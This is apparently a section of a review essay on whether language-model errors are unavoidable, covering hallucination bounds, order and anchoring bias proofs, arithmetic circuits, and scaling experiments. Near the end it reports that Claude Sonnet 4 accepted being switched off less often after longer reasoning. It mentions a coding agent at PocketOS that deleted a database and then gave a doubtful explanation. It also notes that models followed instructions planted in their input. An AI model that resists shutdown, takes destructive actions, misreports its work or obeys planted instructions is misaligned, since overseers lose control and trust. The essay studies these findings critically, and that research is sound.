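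If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, nothing the model has learned depends on it. The supplement to the *Nature* article therefore treats the birthday as if it were drawn at random after training. Whatever dates the model accepts, it then gets half of the test items about that person wrong on average. The error rate in the model's writing is at least roughly twice its error rate on the test, and therefore at least roughly the share of birthday statements in real text that concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen.

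Nobody can observe that share directly, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate it. A statement removed from the training data would be new to a model trained on the rest exactly when it had occurred only once. So the share of statements that occur once estimates the chance that the next statement will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only ones that give that person's birthday, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

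The "about" matters for smaller data sets. With 99% probability, the full bound for a perfectly calibrated model is

share seen exactly once − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N

where N is the number of training examples. There are 364 wrong dates for each birthday. With a share of 20% and a million examples, the guaranteed error rate is just under 8%. With 100 million examples it is 18%. Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound is nearly the best possible. They describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen, guesses at random among the dates for everyone else, and says "I don't know" as often as the training text does. Its error rate barely exceeds the share of facts seen once.

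More data therefore helps only to the extent that it repeats facts. The capitals of countries appear often, and models rarely get them wrong. But models often invent references to books and articles, although most publications appear in many places. The bound doesn't explain these errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

Here, a model is calibrated if it produces the statements to which it assigns high probability about as often as they occur in real text. This differs from the usual sense, in which a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Pre-training encourages the first kind of calibration. If a model produced such statements too rarely, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would lower the training penalty, so training that has reached a minimum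 leaves δ, the gap between the two frequencies, near zero. A model that produces statements of ignorance more often than human writers do is therefore miscalibrated in this sense, even if those statements are honest.

The theorem need not apply to a finished assistant, because it can decline to answer. An earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) states that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been through pre-training and nothing else. As a counterexample, it describes a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's summary of the work, also titled *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

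The counterexample is valid, but few people would pay for that program. The better a model's guesses are, the more usefulness it loses by abstaining. A model that declines to guess unknown birthdays gives up one right answer for every 364 wrong ones it avoids, so it loses little usefulness. If it declines questions on which it is 90% likely to be right, it gives up nine right answers for every wrong one it avoids.

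The model also has to tell these cases apart, which OpenAI claims can be easier than knowing the answers. For example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know", while one with a little has to estimate how reliable its answers are. This seems plausible for whole languages but less obvious for single facts. Kalai and colleagues attribute the hallucinations that remain after later training to tests that reward guessing.

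Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that giving up calibration would not be enough to avoid hallucination, at least in Kalai and Vempala's original setting. They define innovation as the probability that a model produces a statement that wasn't in its training data. A model that innovates at all will hallucinate with high probability, calibrated or not, and more training data alone doesn't prevent this.

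The result depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays. For arithmetic, it would mean that a model that had never seen the sum 14,159 + 26,535 had no more reason to answer 40,694 than 40,695. But a model that has learned to add can produce new statements that are true. And a model that says "I don't know", a phrase in its training data, isn't producing a new statement. So the theorem rules out avoiding errors by inventing facts in a less human-like proportion, but it doesn't rule out avoiding them by abstaining or reasoning.

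Kalai and colleagues give another example, in which the model's design causes the errors. Language models of the 1980s often predicted each word from the two words before it. Such a model can't finish both "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…" correctly, because in each case its only input is "out of". If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. This impossibility proof is valid, but engineers avoided the limit by building models that read more than two words.

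### Does reading from left to right make bias inevitable?

*Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) similarly claims that three biases are mathematically inevitable in models that write one token at a time, as current ones do: favouring what comes first, anchoring, and giving different answers when the same items are reordered. This would matter wherever a model ranks job applicants or grades other models' answers.

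Most current language models are transformers. In each layer, attention weights that add up to 1 determine how much information each token takes from itself and from other tokens. Causal masking limits each token to information from itself and earlier tokens, so the first token can influence all the others and the last can influence none of them.

Wu, Guo and Yiu add up the attention that a position receives and call the total its positional privilege. In a layer where each of four tokens spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the first token receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08, and the fourth receives 1/4. They claim that earlier positions have more privilege however the model distributes its attention.

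That is false. Suppose there are three tokens, where each of the first two attends almost entirely to itself and the third attends almost entirely to the second. The second token then receives total attention of about 2, and the first about 1. The proof works only if later tokens attend equally to both of the positions it compares, which Wu, Guo and Yiu do not assume.

Their theorem about order states that, for at least one input, reordering the parts changes the output. They prove it by contradiction. If reordering never changed the output, position would make no difference, but they have already assumed that the output depends on both content and position. The theorem is therefore very nearly the assumption restated. It is also harmless, because a model should respond differently to "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". The theorem doesn't show that order matters where it shouldn't, or that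 the first item has the advantage.

The anchoring theorem starts from the fact that a model gives some attention to an irrelevant number that precedes a question. Wu, Guo and Yiu infer that the answer must contain some information about the number, and estimate how much by multiplying the number of layers, the average attention and the information available in each layer. But later steps in the network can cancel this information or leave it unused. For example, a model that answers "42" to every question may attend to the irrelevant number as much as any other model does, yet its answer contains no information about that number.

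The estimate fails in simple cases. For a typical model, it multiplies 32 layers by an attention of 0.05 and by 2 nats (a unit of information), which gives at least 3.2 nats. A yes-or-no answer can carry at most 0.69 nats. The paper calls the figure an order-of-magnitude estimate, but a lower bound cannot exceed the maximum. Even a real trace wouldn't have to pull the answer towards the number.

The last theorem concerns how many runs of the model it takes to remove the effect of order. Running the model on every possible order of the items and averaging the results removes the effect exactly. For n items this takes n! runs, which is 3,628,800 for ten items, and Wu, Guo and Yiu conclude that exact removal is infeasible in practice. With two items, as when a model judges which of two answers is better, it takes two runs.

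For longer lists, the bias can be reduced by averaging over a random sample of orders. By the paper's own formula, the remaining bias after k runs is at most 0.5/√k, however many items there are. Reducing it to 0.01 therefore takes (0.5/0.01)² = 2,500 runs, though the paper gives a figure of around 10,000. On either figure, more computation reduces the bias, and 25 runs are enough if a remaining bias of 0.1 is acceptable.

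Instead of averaging, a developer can put the items in alphabetical order before the model sees them. Every order the user might choose then produces the same input, and so the same answer, in a single run. But the model might now favour whatever comes first in the alphabet. To avoid that too, the developer can have the model score each item in a separate run and pick the item with the highest score. No item then comes before another, but ten items take ten runs, and the model can't compare items side by side, which matters for some tasks. Both methods work with an ordinary left-to-right model.

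Changing the architecture can also avoid the bias towards early items. Wu, Guo and Yiu say that bidirectional encoders, in which every token can attend to both earlier and later tokens, do not have it. Such a model still needs information about word order to process a sentence, so removing the mask on later tokens allows it to treat early and late items equally but does not guarantee that it will.

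They also tested twelve models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. The models made numerical estimates after reading eight sentences that included an irrelevant number, which had less effect the later it appeared. The results show that the models were biased, but not that the bias was unavoidable. Among the models they list, the rate of anchoring ranged from 38% for Mistral-Large to 51% for Llama-3-70B. These models all have the same causal mask, so something else must account for the difference.

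In a study of 289 people, anchoring was stronger when the anchor number came before the background information than when it came after. Wu, Guo and Yiu report a difference of 0.52 standard deviations, within the range of 0.35 to 0.55 that they had predicted from their theory. But the averages and standard deviations they give imply a difference of about 0.79, well above that range.

The paper presents the cost theorem as support for Lieder and Griffiths' view that biases can be the best use of limited resources. To support that view, the theorem would have to show that even the least resource-intensive remedy is worse overall than leaving the bias in place, but it covers only a resource-intensive one.

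### Unavoidable for which system?

A program that must be right whatever the truth might be cannot, even in principle, avoid error, but nobody needs such a program. Bowen Xu's argument is about a system people do want, one that copes with whatever comes up. The argument rules out a guarantee that such a system will never be wrong, but leaves open how often it will be wrong.

False statements about one-off facts are unavoidable in principle for a model that faithfully imitates its training text. Developers build such models as the first stage of making an assistant, and the theorems give a minimum error rate for them. But the imitation comes from the training objective, which developers can later change to reward admitting ignorance. The finished assistant can therefore avoid these errors, though it will also withhold some right answers. It can recover many of those answers by using a search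 engine or a database, which takes extra work. If a fact isn't recorded anywhere, the system still can't give the right answer, but it can avoid an error by saying it doesn't know.

Order effects can be avoided, but the computation required ranges from a single run on a sorted list to thousands of runs on shuffled lists. *Bias by Necessity* does not establish a minimum level of anchoring or how much computation it would take to avoid anchoring.

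None of these proofs sets a minimum rate of harmful error for an assistant that can look things up and decline to answer. They also do not show how low the rate can go with realistic amounts of data and computation, so researchers have to find that out by experiment.

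## Evidence from error patterns and internal mechanisms that models use heuristics

A model's errors can be a side effect of heuristics only if the model uses them. Researchers have looked for heuristics by studying which questions models get wrong and by tracing the calculations inside the network.

### Accuracy that depends on the probability of the answer

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reported in *Embers of Autoregression* that GPT-4 counted 30 letters far more reliably than 29. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the same bias towards common text on eleven tasks, including decoding a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. When reversing a list of words, it was right 97% of the time for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones.

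How common the task was also affected accuracy. A shift of 13 places appears over 100 times more often online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when it was 12.

A system could make such errors by combining an unreliable reading of the cipher with a preference for common words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reading favours the right word over a wrong one by 3 to 2, but the wrong word is ten times as common. By Bayes' rule, the odds are 20 to 3 in favour of the wrong word. If the reading favoured the right word by 1,000 to 1, the odds would be 100 to 1 in favour of the right word. So a preference for common words helps with ordinary sentences when the reading is poor but has little effect when it is good.

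Results from o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length, fit this account. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that the model decoded 47% of the least likely messages and 92% of the most likely ones. Both figures are much higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them remained. The model did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones until the tasks got harder, for instance when every word in a list to be sorted began with "i". It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%) but used far more tokens, so extra computation seems to have made up for the unfamiliarity of the task.

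Small models still favoured some alphabet shifts over others in 2026. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random letters and asked which of 26 shifts had produced them. Random letters favour no shift, yet every model preferred some, and the preferences differed between models. This suggests that the frequency of each shift in ordinary text isn't the whole explanation, because models trained on similar text should then have similar preferences.

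These experiments can't show how often such errors occur in everyday use, because McCoy and colleagues deliberately picked tasks on which models were likely to fail. They also don't show what procedure produces the errors.

### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

Each layer of a transformer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron computes a number, called its activation, from the text so far. It then adds a fixed pattern, scaled by its activation, to the network's internal state. This pattern can make particular output tokens more likely.

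Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used this structure to find out how four models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, and the older Pythia and GPT-J) do simple arithmetic. They ran a model on a problem such as "226 − 68 =", but replaced one component's activation with its activation on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If this made 158 less likely and 38 more likely, the component mattered. The components that mattered form what researchers call a circuit. When the team replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, the circuit kept 96% of the full model's performance on problems the model had solved correctly. They measured performance by the score of the right answer relative to the highest-scoring token.

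Within the circuit, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to do the arithmetic in the middle and late layers. One neuron activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a range of values for one of the two numbers, to a remainder after division, or to a pattern of digits. No single neuron computes the answer, but many small increases together make it the most likely token. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

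They tested the account by switching neurons off. Setting all the neurons for one rule to zero cut accuracy on the problems to which that rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems. Pythia answered almost no problems correctly after they switched off 25 neurons per layer whose rules matched the problem.

The heuristics account explains the models' successes better than their failures. Problems that Llama 3 got wrong had more matching neurons than problems it got right, so missing rules did not cause the errors. On the problems it got wrong, the matching neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support, but that doesn't explain why their support was weaker.

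Gigerenzer and Brighton's complaint about vague labels also applies here, since with enough types of rule a researcher could find a match for almost any neuron. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule, using categories they drew up after looking at the neurons. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) avoids part of this problem by deriving the candidate rules from the task. For example, a rule based only on the numbers would rank 900 grams above 2 kilograms. The study compares how well each candidate, including the correct rule, predicts a model's answers.

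### Two paths to 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they built an approximate copy of the model in which "features" replace neurons. A feature is a unit that is active only on certain kinds of input, so people can often tell what it represents. The researchers traced which features influenced which others, then checked the result by changing those features in the original model.

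For "36 + 59", two paths run side by side:

1. On the approximate path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
2. On the exact path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which works like an entry in an addition table. It activates a feature for a sum ending in 5.
3. The two results combine, and 95 is the number near 92 that ends in 5.

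Each path ignores part of the information, so each fits the definition of a heuristic. Together they give the exact answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. A network can therefore use many heuristics and still make no errors on a task.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside sums, such as when the model completes a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998. But when a user asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. This mismatch is another reason to doubt the explanation the coding agent at PocketOS gave for deleting the database.

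*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines how carrying errors arise when Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, adds three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it needs the carry from the right before it has written the digits there. The paper found that the model's internal state varies smoothly with the sum of the columns to the right, measured in units of the current column. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens and units contribute 1.51 to the hundreds column, so the carry is 1. In 248 + 351, they contribute 0.99, so the carry is 0, but a model that slightly overestimated this sum would carry 1 and write 6 instead of 5 as the first digit. Wen and colleagues propose that noise in this estimate causes the model's frequent off-by-one errors. Consistent with this, the errors cluster where the sum is close to a whole number.

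### A familiar name and an unfamiliar fact

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a circuit behind hallucination, which matters more for safety. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features appear to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises because features for an unknown name strengthen the "can't answer" features, which outweigh others that promote naming a sport. When asked about Michael Jordan, it replies "Basketball" because features for a known person suppress the "can't answer" features.

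The circuit fails when the name is familiar but the fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. The known-person features were weakly active and suppressed the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the known-person features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When they activated such features for Batkin, it named an apparently random sport. The circuit is a heuristic because it uses familiarity with a name as a substitute for knowledge of the fact.

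The explanation is incomplete. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the changes to features worked only when they were much larger than the features' normal activity.

Other models seem to reach the same error differently from Haiku, in which declining is the default and recognition removes it. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before each model wrote anything, they compared its scores for the likeliest first token of an answer and the likeliest first token of an "I don't know". On average, the answer token scored higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions. Parts of the network that favour answering act in earlier layers, and parts that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result.

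A network can also contain a signal that an answer would be false and still give that answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a signal that perfectly separated invented places, such as "Norlandia", from real ones but lowered the scores of words that begin a refusal.

Training a model to decline doesn't always fix this. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that training with 1,000 false answers as examples worked poorly on hallucinations whose internal states depended on the particular subject, which may include cases like Karpathy's. Even after training on this kind of hallucination, models declined only 33% of new questions of the same kind.

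### How far the findings reach

These studies cover a handful of tasks, and most of the models have 1 to 14 billion parameters. None of the circuits comes from a leading model of 2026. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published only the successes. Even those examples capture only a small part of what the model does.

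Within arithmetic, the narrow rules do seem fairly general. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found that three Llama 3 models use many of the same neurons for arithmetic in symbols, word problems and Python code. A model sometimes solved a problem in one format but failed it in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt to the failed one corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. However, the shared neurons help write the answer into the network's internal state, so the copying may partly transfer the answer itself rather than repair the calculation.

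Newer systems can avoid some of these shortcuts by handing the work to a program. McCoy and colleagues suggested adding a module that runs Python code, since running code involves no judgement of what is probable. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that such tools become necessary when a task requires tracking an exact state through many steps. In its tests of twelve models, including the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1, accuracy fell as the number of steps grew. But the tests capped visible output at 8,192 tokens, so some models may have reached the limit before finishing the longest tasks.

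A tool helps only if the model uses it and gives it the right input. A calculator correctly multiplies the numbers it receives, even if one of them is the wrong drug dose. A search engine could find Karpathy's papers, but a model that answers as soon as it recognises his name would not search for them.

### Is the shortcut the best one available?

A shortcut found inside a model may not be the best procedure the model could have learned. Ku and colleagues distinguish the problem a system solves, and its ideal solution, from the procedure the system uses to approximate that solution. The circuit studies describe such procedures. To show that one is the best possible, researchers would have to compare it with others that a network of the same size could have learned from the same data.

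Some evidence suggests that better procedures were available. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to decide between answering and abstaining, using the activations of the circuit they had found. Its choices were right 12.2 percentage points more often than choices based on the original model's scores, and it wrongly abstained 2.5 times less often. If the original rule had made the best use of those activations, reducing one kind of mistake should have increased the other. The small network added little computation. However, it learned from questions labelled as answerable or unanswerable, so the original rule may still have been a good solution to the problem the model was trained on.

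The smallest model that Naganna and colleagues tested solved 21% of multiplication problems written in symbols and 73% of the same problems written as Python code, which it did not run. Its size therefore can't explain most of its failures on the problems in symbols. Wen and colleagues also corrected many of Qwen's carrying errors during calculation by comparing two signals already present in the network.

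The shortcuts may be a sensible use of the model's parameters. A language model uses the same parameters for everything it does, and multiplication is a tiny part of the text it learns to predict. A more exact method might take up parameters that would reduce the training loss more if used for other tasks. None of these studies measures that trade-off.

Nikankin and colleagues also suggest that models may overfit to simple strategies learned early in training. In Pythia, the narrow rules were already the main mechanism at the earliest stage they examined, 23,000 steps into a 143,000-step training run, and later training mostly built on them. If models do overfit in this way, some arithmetic errors depend on the order in which the model learned things, and a different course of training might avoid them without a larger model.

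## Experiments that add parameters or thinking time

If an error results from saving computation, more computation should remove it. Developers can add computation by training a larger model or by letting a trained model reason longer before it answers. Researchers have tried both on many kinds of error. Most errors become rarer, but some stop becoming rarer once models reach a certain size, and a few become more common the longer a model reasons.

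### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The best-known search for errors that grow with model size was a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, which McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe in *Inverse Scaling*. They received 99 proposed tasks and ran them on GPT-3 and other models of the time, the largest of which took about 100,000 times as much computation to train as the smallest. Eleven tasks won third prizes because performance on them declined fairly robustly with scale, but no task met the criteria for a first or second prize.

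McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes. One is that larger models rely more on what they memorised in training and less on the instructions they are given. When asked to repeat a sentence with a typo, small models usually copied the typo, while larger models more often corrected it. Another is that larger models may more closely imitate bad patterns in human writing, such as common mistakes in logic.

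Other tasks contained an easier task that looked like the real one. For example, if someone inserts "not" into a familiar question, a model may answer the familiar version. The last cause was misleading examples. In one task, models had to judge from the odds whether a bet had been worth taking. In all the examples, the good bets had won and the bad ones had lost, so a model could do well by looking only at the outcome. It then misjudged a final bet whose outcome didn't match the odds.

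In each of these explanations, the larger model errs because it applies something it learned that is useful for predicting text to a task that calls for something else, not because it lacks computation.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that when still larger models were included, performance on six of the eleven tasks fell with size and then rose again. With one worked example in the prompt, the trend on every task became either U-shaped or flat. A plausible reason is that the smallest models can do neither the easy task nor the assigned one, medium-sized models do the easy one, and the largest do the assigned one. But as models grew, they first got better and then worse at disregarding an instruction planted in their input. All these models are now several generations old, and the results are mainly useful as a warning against extending a trend to untested models.

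### When large models write too much

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in ordinary test questions, using 31 models and 1,485 problems. On 48% of the problems, models with at least 70 billion parameters did better than models with up to 10 billion. On 115 problems (7.7%), the small models did better, averaging 66.1% against the large models' 41.5%.

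This gap exaggerates the disadvantage of size, because Hakim selected the 115 problems for having such a gap. If every model in two groups of five had a 60% chance of solving any problem, the first group would do better on 37% of the problems by luck alone, with an average lead of 32 percentage points on those problems. Real models tend to fail on the same problems, so luck probably has a smaller effect than in this example, but it can still produce a large gap.

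Hakim then tested whether large models make mistakes because they write too much. Three small and four larger models answered the 115 problems again, with and without an instruction to be brief. Two of the larger models had 32 and 67 billion parameters, below the original cut-off. Without the instruction, the small models scored 84.4% and the larger ones 40.2%. With it, the larger models gained 26.3 points and the small ones lost 3.1, so the gap shrank from 44.2 points to 14.8. The larger models overtook the small ones on school mathematics and science questions, but the gap did not narrow on yes-or-no questions about a passage of text.

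If Hakim is right, these errors come from using too much computation rather than too little. His explanation is plausible, but selection affects this experiment too. The larger models had failed these problems with the original prompt, so almost any new prompt would probably have turned some failures into successes. A new prompt that did not ask for brevity would have been a useful comparison.

### Local declines in models that read images

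In *On the Limits of Scale* (October 2026), Saxena, Suglia and colleagues tested more recent models, which answer questions about images. They gave 29,386 questions to 19 models from four families, and compared every pair of models within a family on each type of question. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons, the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly than the larger one. In the Molmo 2 family, for instance, the model with 4 billion parameters got 79% of the jigsaw questions right, and the one with 8 billion got 59%.

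Few of these declines are part of a steady trend. On questions about the mechanics of materials, scores in the InternVL family rose from 27.6% for the smallest model to 62.1% for the second largest, with dips along the way, but the largest model scored 27.6% again. When Saxena and colleagues compared only the smallest and largest model in each family, the smaller one led by five or more in only 9 of 666 comparisons. So a somewhat larger model may well be worse at a particular task, but a much larger one seldom is. The models in a family can also differ in their training data and in how they process images, so it is hard to attribute the declines to size.

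A smaller model can also appear better because the official answer is wrong. To check for this, Saxena and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 1,300 questions that only the smaller model had answered correctly. The categories were genuine errors by the larger model, faulty or ambiguous questions, and answers in the wrong format. GPT-5.4 classed 97.4% as genuine errors and none as format problems. Three of the researchers then labelled 127 of the questions themselves, and by majority vote classed 84.3% as genuine errors. The researchers rightly use the lower figure. Most of the errors are therefore real, but this check doesn't show what caused them.

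All these models had answered without reasoning first. When the researchers told both models in each pair to reason step by step, the smaller model's median lead fell from eight questions to zero. Because these cases were selected for a large lead, some of this drop would occur in any retest. The smaller model also became less accurate in two thirds of the cases, so improvement in the larger model was not the only reason the lead shrank.

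### Which cognitive biases shrink with size

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight biases known from psychology. It used 220 scenarios written with psychologists' help, varied their details, and collected over 2.8 million responses. The average share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

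Qwen2.5 is the most useful model family for studying the effect of size because Knipper and colleagues tested seven versions of it. The table gives the percentage of biased answers for four of those versions, calculated from the paper's reported scores.

| Bias | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability (overrating what comes easily to mind) | 36 | 20 | 5 | 2 |
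| Anchoring (staying close to an irrelevant number) | 44 | 42 | 28 | 24 |
| Overattribution (blaming character, not circumstances) | 54 | 40 | 42 | 33 |
| Confirmation (favouring what one already believes) | 60 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Framing (reacting to how a choice is worded) | 70 | 64 | 40 | 44 |
| Prospect theory (weighing losses more than gains) | 59 | 38 | 34 | 37 |
| Interpretation (reading a meaning into an ambiguous event) | 79 | 49 | 29 | 36 |
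| Representativeness (judging by resemblance) | 57 | 53 | 60 | 60 |
| Average | 57 | 39 | 31 | 31 |

Availability bias almost disappeared, anchoring roughly halved, and representativeness did not fall. Most of the other biases fell and then levelled off, and the average bias was no lower at 72 billion parameters than at 32 billion.

Anchoring did not decline with size in every model family. In Llama 3, the share of anchored answers was 36% with 1 billion parameters and 35% with 70 billion, though it was higher in between. This may be partly because the scoring counts irrelevant answers as unbiased, which can make a very weak model look resistant to anchoring.

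Some of the "biased" answers may not be errors. In one scenario, a model had to decide who was more likely to be a photographer: Benjamin, who had tattoos and a baggy designer shirt, or James, who was formally dressed. Knipper and colleagues count "Benjamin" as biased and "it could be either" as correct. But if tattoos are even slightly more common among photographers than among other people, Bayes' rule makes Benjamin the better guess. Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with engineers and lawyers was a fairer test, because participants ignored proportions they had been told. If the other scenarios are like the photographer one, larger models may keep giving the "biased" answer because it is a reasonable use of weak evidence.

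Training a model to reason at length helped, although increasing model size did not. QwQ-32B has as many parameters as Qwen2.5-32B but writes out long chains of reasoning. It gave biased answers 20% of the time on average, compared with 31% for Qwen2.5-32B. For representativeness, the rates were 41% and 60%. The two models were trained differently, so the extra thinking time may not explain the whole difference.

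*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested only GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which is too few models to show an effect of size. It did find that biases remain in fairly large models. On opinion questions, the models chose the first option 77–79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. Instructions to disregard the order greatly reduced this bias, but similar warnings about biases in judgement, such as anchoring, lowered accuracy by 4.4 points.

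Huang and colleagues also cut the share of biased answers by 26–32% by changing the internal activations of the two open models. This lowered Llama's scores on 25 other tests by less than one point on average, but correcting the judgement biases in Qwen lowered scores by 19 points. These biases would then be avoidable, but avoiding them would reduce other abilities rather than require more computation. Changes in random directions reduced the biases nearly as much, so the researchers may not have found where the biases are stored.

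### The newsvendor problem

Some researchers argue that more advanced models can be less rational. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) tested this in *Large Language Newsvendor* with a standard problem in business research. A seller must order stock before knowing demand, and unsold items are worthless. Suppose each item costs 3 and sells for 12, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. Ordering one more item pays as long as the chance of selling it is above 3/12, or one quarter, so the best order is 225. If each item costs 9 instead, the chance must be above three quarters, and the best order is 75.

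People tend to order too close to the middle, averaging 177 and 134 in an earlier experiment. GPT-4 ordered 182 and 175, GPT-4o 176 and 169, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters 148 and 158. Liu and colleagues also report that the bias persisted when they gave the models the formula for the best order.

They describe a "paradox of intelligence", in which the more sophisticated GPT-4 was the least rational. But in their figures for this version of the problem, GPT-4 came closest to the best order when the item was cheap and was furthest from it when the item was expensive. None of the models reacted much to the cost, and Llama even ordered more when the item cost more. Three models from different stages of development can't establish a trend, especially since OpenAI has not published the sizes of two of them.

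### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between test-time methods that extend a single chain of reasoning, those that sample many answers and choose among them, and those that search through partial solutions. These methods can fail in different ways, so a harmful effect of one need not apply to the others. Most of the evidence of harm concerns single chains.

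In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which they expected longer reasoning to hurt performance. They varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked for a certain amount of reasoning. In the natural version, they let the model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question, and ranked them by reasoning length, from shortest to longest.

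In one task, models had to count two objects. The prompt might mention an apple and an orange, add irrelevant statements about probability, and ask how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as it reasoned longer. When the irrelevant material was Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 had stable accuracy on the probability version when the researchers set the amount of reasoning, and it improved with longer reasoning on the Python version.

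The OpenAI models failed differently, by treating an easy question as a famous hard one. One prompt said that a room of people had a 50.7% chance of containing two with the same birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer is one, but models often started working on the birthday paradox. Adding irrelevant statements made o3 more accurate, presumably because the paradox became harder to recognise. As when Claude 3.5 Haiku invented a paper by Karpathy, the models responded to something familiar instead of the actual question.

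Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with grades. Claude Opus 4 relied on study hours when it answered immediately, but with more reasoning it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. This seems to fit Gigerenzer and Brighton's argument, because a prediction based mainly on one good cue did better than one that took more into account. When the prompt included the grades of 8 or 16 other students, longer reasoning did little or no harm to the predictions of nearly all the models. Without those examples, the effect varied between models, and Qwen3-32B improved with more reasoning.

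The researchers also tested logic puzzles, such as working out who lives in which house from a list of clues. When the models chose how long to reason, longer attempts were less accurate for Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1. The shortest attempts tended to work through the clues systematically, while the longest often tested one guess after another and went back over earlier deductions. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning, the results were much less consistent, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then rose again as the amount increased.

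Gema and colleagues asked models how they felt about being switched off, and offered answers such as "I am okay with that". With more reasoning, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and hardly changed for DeepSeek R1. The researchers singled out this task because its trend was clear, and most of their other safety tests showed flat or noisy results. A multiple-choice answer is also weak evidence of what a model would do if someone tried to switch it off. But the result is a good reason to run safety tests with the amount of reasoning that users will get.

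These declines are not typical of reasoning tasks. On standard arithmetic tests, the models remained highly accurate however long they reasoned. Their performance also declined little with longer reasoning on the tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, so the errors that grew with model size are mostly different from those that grew with thinking time.

### Does the extra thinking cause the errors?

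Long chains of reasoning can be less accurate because the problems are harder, not because the model thought for longer. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at various problems. Eighty finish within 1,000 tokens, and 95% of those are right. The other 20 are on harder problems, where 40% would be right if the model stopped at 1,000 tokens and 50% if it continued to 4,000. A chart of accuracy against length would show a fall from 95% to 50%, although the extra thinking improved accuracy on the harder problems.

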